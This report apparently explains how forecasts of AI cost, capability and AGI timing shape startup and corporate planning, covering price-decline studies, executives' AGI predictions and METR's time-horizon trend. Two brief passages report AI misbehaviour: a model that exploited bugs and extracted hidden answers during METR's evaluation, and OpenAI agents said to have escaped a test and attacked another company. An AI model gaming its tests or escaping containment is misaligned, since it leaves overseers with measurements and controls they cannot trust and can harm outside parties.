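# How expectations of rapid AI progress shape startup and corporate strategy

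## What does it mean to plan around AI that keeps improving?

Companies that build or buy artificial intelligence (AI) commit money and staff and choose product designs months or years before they know how capable or cheap AI will be. Few other business inputs change this quickly. A feature that costs too much to run in January may cost almost nothing by the next summer, and a product that took a year to build may become a standard function of someone else's model. Expectations about AI progress therefore affect ordinary decisions, such as how to price a contract or how large a support team should be.

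### The layers of the industry

The companies at the base of the AI industry design chips and build data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI models run. Their spending is mostly capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets, and they make it well before they earn revenue from it. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use those chips to train the most capable general-purpose models. Application companies build products for particular jobs on top of a model, usually one that someone else trained. Their customers often buy these products as software as a service (SaaS), meaning they subscribe to software delivered over the web, commonly at a price per user.

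These layers overlap. Google designs chips, runs data centres, trains the Gemini models and sells finished products to the public, so an application company that builds on Gemini is buying from a possible competitor.

Companies rent models through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. The application company's software sends text over the internet to the lab, whose computers run the model and return an answer. The lab charges for both input and output by the token, a fragment of a word. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists Neon's price as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A request with 10,000 tokens of documents and a 1,000-token reply therefore costs 4.5 cents. Agents, which work through a task in many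 steps, cost much more to run. Neon averaged $6.44 per task on the firm's main set of tests.

Labs sell several models at once, so the application company also has to choose how much capability to pay for. According to a Google slide that the programmer Simon Willison described on his weblog, the smaller Gemini 4 Hydrogen is half the price of Neon and scores 54 on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with Neon's 61. Some companies add little more than an interface and a set of instructions to the rented model, and people in the industry call such a product a wrapper. Others put most of their work into the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory, instructions and checks.

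Companies can also use a model with open weights instead of renting one from a lab. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines a model as having open weights when its developer releases the trained weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download and run. Closed models are available only from their owners. The newsletter Interconnects AI counts just four substantive sellers of closed models by API, and a far more crowded field of open ones.

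### From forecast to commitment

A forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability is usually called a timeline, and the level that comes up most often is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Here AGI means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but definitions differ, and the differences matter to anyone who has to act on a date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives an example from November 2026 in *Our latest work*, its running list of findings. Epoch tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, not even the two models at the top of its capabilities index. A company might think it can soon stop hiring if "AGI" means the best test scores, but it has to keep recruiting if the term means a replacement for a member of staff. A company planning around an executive's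 date for AGI therefore needs to know which definition the executive meant.

Most commitments depend on a forecast narrower than the arrival of AGI. Someone predicts that a model will do a certain task reliably, or at a certain cost, by a certain month. That guess goes into a budget or product plan. The company then signs contracts, builds or hires based on it, which makes it expensive to change plans later.

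Suppose a startup sells software for reviewing insurance claims, and today's AI model makes mistakes on long files. The engineers could spend four months writing checks to catch those mistakes, but that work will be wasted if the next model stops making them. If they skip the checks and the next model is no better, the product will fail in front of customers.

The startup's investors face a similar problem when they decide what to fund. Suppose the startup spends more to process each claim than the customer pays. Looking at the same accounts, an investor who expects model costs to fall tenfold in a year sees a temporary loss, while one who expects them only to halve sees a business that loses more money with every sale.

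Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's list. A lab has to turn customers away if it reserves too little capacity and pays for idle chips if it reserves too much. The claims startup faces a smaller version of this choice, because sellers may offer a discount for committing to a volume in advance. A 20% discount is a poor bargain if it ties the startup for a year to a model that a much cheaper one will soon match.

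Hiring is slower to undo than a software decision. The startup could take on ten claims reviewers to handle the cases the model gets wrong, or two engineers to reduce the number of such cases. Recruiting and training the reviewers takes months, so hiring them makes sense only if the model's weaknesses last longer than that.

### Three moving quantities

The cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), dates the measured trend from 2023.

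Roodman and Bye's most striking example is a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on it for about 30 cents a question, and just under 18 months later a newer one matched that score for four hundredths of a cent. That 725-fold drop is too unusual to use as a normal planning assumption, since the average rate would produce a drop of about 47-fold over 18 months. The difference fits a pattern across their data, in which costs fall 75-fold a year when models first reach a level of performance but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Costs should therefore fall faster for tasks that only the newest models can do than for tasks that models mastered long ago.

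Other studies find slower price declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) matches 21,024 posted prices to a scale of model capability and finds that the price per token, at constant quality, fell only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Nearly all of this decline came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price, while the posted prices of individual models fell only about 7% a year. Half of the total decline came in two months of 2025, and the quality-adjusted price did not fall over the first seven months of 2026.

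Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu follows the whole market's price list. A startup willing to change models every few months is closer to Roodman and Bye's case, but the 13-fold figure still looks like the optimistic end for real work. Zhu was able to run one check for leaked test material on nine benchmarks, and six showed signs that such material may have entered training data. Leaving those six out slowed the estimated price fall considerably under two of the three methods. A cheap new model with the same exam score as an expensive old one may therefore be worse at reviewing claims. Zhu also found no clear fall in the price per completed task, although the data are thin and, as Zhu says, can't be used to test Epoch's estimate.

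New models arrive every few weeks. Neon, released on November 18, 2026, was Google's fourth in seven weeks, by Artificial Analysis' count. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Neon replaced Argon, an earlier Gemini 4 model, in the Gemini app. New releases are not always much more capable. Neon scored only one point above its sibling Carbon, and its main attractions were its speed and a cost per task about 17% lower than Carbon's standard cost. Prices can also rise. Google launched Carbon at a discount that was due to end on November 30, after which the price per token would double, so an application company that had budgeted on the launch price would face higher costs in December.

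Models also don't always arrive on schedule. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported in early September that Google had still not released Gemini 3.5 Pro, the flagship its chief executive had promised for June. The general trend was a decent guide to Google's output that summer, but the promised date would have misled a customer waiting for that model.

The third quantity is the time it takes for open-weight models to catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were released a month earlier. The gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better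 open model.

Epoch AI's own index shows open models trailing closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag varies by field and is longer in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Open models appeal to buyers mostly because of price. In September, the best open model scored three points below the best closed model and cost 60% as much, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The saving may be far larger for many routine tasks, up to 50-fold according to Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Mozilla campaigns for open technology, so the 50-fold figure is best read as an upper limit.

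### A startup with 18 months of cash

Suppose the claims startup has 18 months of runway, the time before its cash runs out. It wants to offer a feature in which an agent reads a whole claim file and drafts a decision. The feature works, but each run costs $2 in model fees, and customers will pay only enough to cover 20 cents of that.

If costs fall 13-fold a year, the cost of a run after *t* months is $2 divided by 13 to the power *t*/12. That gives about $1.05 after three months, 55 cents after six, 29 cents after nine and 15 cents after twelve. The cost falls below the 20-cent line during month 11, when about seven months of cash are left. By month 18 a run costs about 4 cents.

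The other published rates give the startup a very different year and a half:

| Assumed fall in cost | Cost per run at month 18 | When it reaches 20 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, average) | 4 cents | Month 11 |
| 10-fold a year (*The Price of Progress*, upper estimate) | 6 cents | Month 12 |
| 5-fold a year (*The Price of Progress*, lower estimate) | 18 cents | Month 18 |
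| 40% a year (Zhu, all models, per token) | 93 cents | After about four and a half years |
| 7% a year (Zhu, staying on the same model) | $1.80 | After about 33 years |

The last two rows assume that a run always uses the same number of tokens. This is optimistic, because newer models sometimes use more. Neon used about 15% more output tokens per task than Carbon did. Even so, the startup's prospects depend heavily on the forecast. At 13-fold, it has time to sell the feature and show the results to new investors. At 5-fold, the feature becomes affordable just as the money runs out, too late to help. A company benefits from the fall in cost only if it keeps moving its work to cheaper models. One that stays on its original model saves almost nothing, while one that always moves to the best model available gets more capability for its money but may not save any.

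Raschka's dates suggest that one lab would release roughly six improved models in 18 months. Claude Fable 5 was on sale 177 days before December 3, 2026, and by that day both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 had followed it, with Fable 5.1 arriving after about 12 weeks. If all four major sellers of closed models kept up that pace, the startup would see around two dozen. Counting every release, in the way that gives Google four in seven weeks, would push the total for a single company above 40, but most of those would be variations in size and price. Six is therefore the more useful number for planning. With each of those six models, the startup should rerun its old claims to find out whether the $2 feature now costs 50 cents, or whether a task it had written off now works.

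The startup's competitors can run the same test on the same day, and when the feature becomes affordable in month 11, it becomes affordable for every company that can rent the model. By then, at the lags Raschka measured, open models that rivals can download will probably have matched the closed model the startup began with. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that a fixed level of capability is hard to turn into a lasting market advantage, so companies have to keep improving their models or be better at something else, such as integration with a customer's other systems. The ten months before the feature pays for itself are therefore the important ones for the claims startup, which can use them to connect its software to insurers' records and collect past claims for testing new models, rather than just wait for the price to fall.

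## How soon do AI executives say general AI will arrive, and how good is their record?

By late 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies were giving dates for AGI that ranged from "now" to about 2029, but they didn't all mean the same thing by the term. Dario Amodei of Anthropic meant a system that could do a Nobel laureate's work. Elon Musk's earliest date was for AI that could do anything a person can do on a computer, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI let listeners decide what counted as AGI.

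### Dates and definitions

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, usually talks about a "country of geniuses in a data center" rather than AGI. The idea comes from his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes a system that can use any interface people use for digital work, has the intellectual ability of a Nobel Prize winner or better, and can interact with the physical world. He wrote that it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer.

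Dario Amodei gave odds in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He put the chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years at 90% early in the conversation and at 95% or more later on. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to three years. Together, these figures imply roughly even odds of arrival by early 2029 and a 40 to 45% chance of arrival in the seven years after that. A company that plans only for arrival within three years therefore leaves out nearly half of his forecast.

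Amodei attributed about five percentage points of his remaining doubt to shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys its chip factories. He attributed another five to work whose quality is hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. He recalled predicting 2026, maybe 2027, in his essay, but the essay was less definite. He said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two.

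Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, wants a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, so high scores on narrow tests wouldn't count. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes the "Einstein Test" that Hassabis has proposed for such a system. Researchers would train it only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915.

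Hassabis quickly shortened his AGI forecast during 2026. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years, according to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In June, at Stanford's business school, he said three to five years, give or take one. By October he was telling the Wall Street Journal's magazine that it would take two to three years and that he was "updating nearer and nearer."

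The middle of his range therefore moved 14 months closer in four months, from mid-2030 to spring 2029. However, the whole October range fits inside the June range if the June range's one-year margin is included, so Hassabis may have changed his emphasis more than his estimate. His earlier forecasts are also uncertain, because other outlets reported longer windows from him at the start of the year, as Kanchwala notes. He was no longer running the lab by October. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported his departure from that job in August.

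Musk, whose companies build the Grok models, has predicted different dates for different thresholds. On August 31, 2026, he wrote that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, excluding work that requires "shaping atoms". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes the post in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026). A month earlier, Musk told The Economist that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humanity combined in about five years. He included knowledge, behaviour and culture in that total, according to *Elon Musk* (2026) in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava.

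The difference is easy to miss. Ingham (2026) reported Musk's July forecast to small businesses deciding whether to adopt AI, under the headline *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*. Someone who read only the headline might think Musk expects AI to match a single person in 2031, but he expects it to overtake people at all digital work four years sooner.

OpenAI's leaders have gone from forecasting AGI to suggesting that it is here. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese account by 龙, reports that chief executive Sam Altman said on a podcast in mid-2026 that AGI was very close and that the company's GPT-5.6 model was near the threshold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. When reporters asked Brockman, the company's president, whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he answered, "I think it might be about this model." He closed the briefing with the words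 "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

Brockman offered this as a personal belief and left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*), but some coverage reported it as an announcement by OpenAI that it had built AGI. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

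OpenAI's own definitions don't settle the question. According to Constantin, OpenAI defines general AI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) quotes the company's charter, which refers to systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A model could plausibly meet the first definition but not the second, which is the one employers care about. Even a newer version of Astra later fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

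Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known executive who disagrees. He has argued for years that language models won't reach human-level intelligence however large they get. He left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which is building a different kind of system.

The forecasts that are still open imply these dates:

| Speaker | When | What should arrive | Implied date |
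|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost all tasks | Early 2027 to early 2028 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | A "country of geniuses" | Even odds by early 2029, at least 90% by early 2036 |
| Hassabis | June 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Mid-2029 to mid-2031, give or take a year |
| Musk | July 2026 | AI that exceeds all human intelligence combined | About 2031 |
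| Musk | August 2026 | Superhuman ability at anything digital | End of 2027 |
| Brockman | September 2026 | AGI, as the reader defines it | Already here |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Amodei has made one forecast that proved fairly clearly right. In 2023 Patel asked him what to expect in three years, and he described a system that would be hard to tell apart from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. By early 2026 Patel agreed that such systems existed. But Patel had also assumed that they would automate large parts of white-collar work, and they hadn't. Someone who had relied on the forecast to plan staffing would have made a serious mistake.

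Amodei's better-known forecast dates from March 2025, when he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. In the interview with Patel, he said this had happened "at least at some places", namely Anthropic and many of the developers who use its models. But many people would take "90% of the code" to mean the world's code, and Amodei offered no count to show that AI was writing that much of it.

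Even on the generous reading, Amodei's prediction implies little about jobs. He complained that people had taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers, and he laid out separate milestones. First AI writes 90% of the lines of code, then all of them. Next it does 90% of an engineer's whole job, including testing and writing memos, and later everything engineers do today. He expects demand for engineers to fall by 90% only after that.

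Patel pointed out that compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, already "write" all the lines in a sense, and Amodei agreed that lines of code are a weak measure. The 90% forecast had come true, at least at Amodei's own company, but he guessed in February 2026 that coding models sped up work overall by only about 15 to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months before. An executive who had cut an engineering team by anything like 90% because of the forecast would have lost far more capacity than the models replaced.

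The clearest miss is Musk's April 2024 guess that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025. Marcus, a long-standing critic of such claims, judges that this didn't come true and points out that the new date of 2027 just postpones the old one. Musk never specified a test, so a defender could point to some contest that a model had won by then. But two months after the deadline, Amodei said, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI," even though he had every commercial reason to announce a machine smarter than any human. His statement is hard to reconcile with Musk's forecast on any reading that matters to a business.

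In the same April 2024 forecast, Musk said that the total "sentient compute" of AI would probably exceed that of all humans in five years, which means 2029. In July 2026 he made a comparable forecast, worded slightly differently, that was still about five years out, which means 2031. The predicted date seems to have slipped by about two years in just over two years.

Altman expected GPT-4 to upend the software industry as soon as it came out in 2023, he told the podcaster David Senra in August 2026. It didn't, because customers kept buying from the same companies and working in the same ways. According to a Chinese summary of the interview, 虎嗅网's *奥特曼最新采访：AI还没有到iPhone时刻，不缺技术缺交互* (2026), he said everyone had been too optimistic about timing. Altman admitted that he still copies, pastes and sorts his email by hand, although he has Codex, his own company's agent, to do it for him.

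In the same conversation, OpenAI head Sam Altman disagreed with Tobi Lütke, head of the online-shop company Shopify, who thinks 2026 is the year in which every business is up for grabs. Altman expects AGI soon but expects its effect on business to take longer. The timeline for business matters more to most companies, and Altman's is relatively cautious.

Altman, who had expected too much of the economy in 2023, underestimated it in 2025. Early that year, OpenAI worried that its revenue wouldn't keep up with the computing power it was buying, so it branched out into consumer apps and media, partly to have a use for the chips. Revenue across the industry then grew faster than expected, and Altman now finds the worry absurd, as 龙 reports.

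These forecasts are too few and too unrepresentative to rank the executives reliably, since people remember the striking ones. Amodei's two successful forecasts were about what a model would be able to do within months or a few years, and neither covered employment. Altman had better information than almost anyone, but he misjudged how fast customers would change and then how fast they would spend.

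### What executives know and what they stand to gain

Executives know things that outsiders don't. When Altman called AGI very close, he was also talking about models that OpenAI had not yet released, and he conceded that he might be too confident about them. Customers first saw Astra in September. Such early knowledge is useful to someone deciding whether to sign a contract this quarter.

It is much less useful for a forecast about 2029. No lab has a 2029 model to look at, so executives have to extrapolate from trends, most of which outsiders can also see. Some of the evidence Amodei gave Patel was public, such as the rise in scores on OSWorld, a test of how well models operate a computer, from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months. Even a company forecasting its own product can be wrong, as Google was about the overdue Gemini 3.5 Pro.

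Insiders can also misjudge how much AI is helping them now. Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20% less done. Amodei replied that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and that its output of new models proved this. The tools in that study are now old, and Anthropic may well be right about its own engineers, but the study is a good reason to ask for measurements when a company describes its own progress.

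Executives also have a commercial interest in their forecasts. A near date for AGI helps a lab raise money and recruit people who want to be there when it happens. Leaving a lab doesn't remove that interest. Hassabis still runs Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug company that raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, as 澎湃新闻 reports. LeCun's scepticism has a commercial side too, because his company needs investors who doubt that language models are enough. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip seller Nvidia, responded to Astra by declaring that AGI had arrived, according to The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* (2026).

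Readers can judge a forecast better if they know what its author would lose by being wrong. AGI was once a term in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, so declaring it could have had legal consequences. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, noted at the Astra briefing that the term no longer triggers anything in a contract. Siegler concludes that OpenAI now uses AGI as a marketing term and loses nothing by doing so, which seems right. Brockman's declaration of AGI may still be sincere, but he made it shortly after the contractual consequences ended.

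Marcus twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars against his forecasts. Musk didn't respond, but that is weak evidence of how confident he was, because a million dollars is a trivial sum to him. LeCun gave up a senior job to back his own view, which is better evidence of conviction.

Spending by the labs is more informative, although it reflects when they expect revenue as well as when they expect the technology. Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying all the computing power it could get if a country of geniuses was a year or two away. Amodei answered that misjudging revenue growth by a year could bankrupt the company. His position is coherent because he is confident about the technology but much less sure when the revenue will follow. He thought that could take another one or two years, or at a stretch five. Most companies that read his forecasts need to know when the revenue will come,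 and Anthropic's budget is a more cautious guide to that than his hunch.

People usually answer this suspicion by pointing out that salespeople don't normally warn customers about their product, as some AI executives have. On the day Astra came out, Altman said in an interview that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", and that progress on safety would probably set the pace of releases from then on. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued that no lab should keep scaling up at maximum speed. Hassabis warned in October that the industry would have a serious security incident within about two years unless safety standards rose.

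The Next Web counters that warnings also serve OpenAI's interests. OpenAI's agents had recently escaped from a test and attacked another company, and it is harder to legislate against a firm that warns about its own products. Warnings also advertise how powerful its models are. This is some reason to discount what OpenAI says, but it explains the company's actions less well. Fried reports that OpenAI held Astra back to add safety tests after finding that its hacking abilities might reach the company's "critical" level, and delaying a flagship product costs revenue. OpenAI's leaders therefore probably believe that their models are powerful and risky.

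People who expected general AI to arrive early were the most likely to start or join AI labs, so the heads of those labs would probably agree on short timelines even if the evidence were weak. They also watch the same benchmarks and one another's releases. Three executives who all say "two to three years" therefore provide much less evidence than three independent estimates would, especially when each is predicting a different kind of system.

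Their dates are also less urgent for a small company than they sound. The claims startup has 18 months of cash, so it has to raise money or turn a profit by mid-2028. Amodei's hunch is that there is an even chance of a "country of geniuses" by early 2029. Even by the estimate of one of the most bullish people in the industry, then, the startup's cash will more likely than not run out before any such system exists. Until then, it will be selling to insurers who, if Altman is right, change their habits slowly.

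## What do independent forecasters and sceptics expect?

Forecasters outside the labs have no model to sell, and most publish their methods, so a planner can see which assumptions lead to each predicted date. Some extend a measured trend, some simulate AI research, and others pool many people's guesses. The best-known sceptics accept that models are improving quickly, but they dispute how much of the improvement on tests carries over to ordinary work and how fast that work can change.

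### METR's time horizon

The most widely used trend comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI agents can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a human. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The model usually finishes several times faster.

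METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt most of the tasks, and times them. It then runs each model six times per task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to how long the task takes a human. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. Results are very uneven, even among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

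Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the time horizons in METR's data file as of October 2026. The longest was for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April, with a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. Horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023.

For a model to have even odds of completing a task that takes a person a month, or 167 working hours, the horizon has to grow from 17.4 hours by a factor of 9.6, which is about 3.3 doublings. At 129 days per doubling, this takes 421 days, from early April 2026 to early June 2027.

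The date changes a lot if the planner changes the inputs. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole record since 2019, much longer than the doubling time since 2023. The table applies both doubling times to several targets. It uses the same ones for 80% success because METR finds that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar.

| Task length | Success rate | Doubling every 129 days | Doubling every 196.5 days |
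|---|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | 80% | July 2027 | April 2028 |
| A working month (167 hours) | 50% | June 2027 | January 2028 |
| A working month (167 hours) | 80% | April 2028 | May 2029 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 50% | September 2028 | December 2029 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 80% | July 2029 | April 2031 |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% on the month-long task pushes the projected date back ten months, even at the fast rate. Projections of 2027 and 2031 may both be correctly calculated from "the METR trend".

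Errors in the starting point matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would shift every date in the 129-day column by about five months. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different set of machine-learning tasks, also finds a doubling time of about five months, but it estimates Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 38 hours, compared with METR's 12.

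It is less clear whether the rate will last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. By Metavert's figures, the leading models crossed most of the easier range during 2024, so the trend since 2023 may overstate how fast they were improving. But the longest measured horizon then rose from 4.9 hours in November 2025 to 17.4 hours in April 2026, which is faster than the trend even though the tasks were harder. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of spending on computing.

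METR's tests may be unable to detect such a slowdown. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks, and only five of its 228 tasks take a person that long. Some models also cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs and extracted hidden answers more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those runs were excluded and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of the three a sound measurement. The extrapolation above therefore starts from about the last point at which the tests were reliable.

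### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is known for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. The group also has a mathematical model that it revises every few months. The model's main milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

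The group used to forecast when the automated coder would arrive from METR's horizons alone. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more methods, partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. The group prefers to track coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the labs. In the simplest version, the gain (uplift minus one) doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo's central guesses were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

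The present uplift is disputed. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 in an April survey, while an experiment by METR found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its own result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay Kokotajlo's date by a year, to May 2029.

The group's third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI developer. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. This agreement is weak evidence, because the same three people chose the inputs to every method and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

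These forecasters have moved their dates a lot in a year. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. By November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely to arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They had changed their minds because of a single METR report about Anthropic.

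In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the group's own scenario with events and found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The scenario was too fast but much closer than most readers expected in 2025. The dates from the group's model are more sensitive to its assumptions than that record suggests. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one of the earlier version's 33 parameters, which controls whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model has eight parameters, and its date for near-complete automation of AI research is about five years later than the group's latest date for a superhuman researcher.

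### Crowds and expert panels

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, collects predictions from volunteers, who enter a probability or a range of dates and can revise their predictions at any time. The site combines these into a community forecast and scores the volunteers once the answer is known. The wording of a question can matter as much as the crowd's judgement. The site's long-running question on general AI requires, among other things, a system that can assemble a model car. Slow progress in robotics would therefore push back the community's forecast date without affecting a company that sells software to insurers.

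The Forecasting Research Institute asks smaller, selected groups of subject specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, for probabilities and reasons. In its 2022 tournament, the median specialist expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so a good record of forecasting politics or economics evidently didn't help much with AI.

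Specialists who follow the trend closely have also guessed too low. On January 14, 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. By early March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). These errors all concern AI's performance on tests. Forecasts of its effect on business have tended to be too high, such as Sam Altman's expectation that GPT-4 would upend the software industry.

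### The case for slower effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. An insurer that buys a better model still has to decide who is responsible for a wrong decision, rewrite its procedures and persuade its staff to trust the results, and new model releases don't speed up that work. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

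Their technical argument is that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, as in coding and mathematics, and is much harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, set out to test more of these open-ended tasks for METR. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The gap may be narrowing, though. A year earlier, METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at this work, and it now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

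The technologist Ramez Naam disputes the trend in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares it with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. An extrapolated METR-style horizon for September 1 was 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam estimates that this is 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon at Google (about 9 minutes). The gap has also been widening.

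Naam's ratios probably exaggerate the gap. The 26.7 hours is an estimate from Epoch AI's capabilities index, and METR has measured nothing that high. The 3.1 hours that METR did measure is about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Some real requests may also be impossible to fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth were impossible, no model could reach an 80% success rate at any task length.

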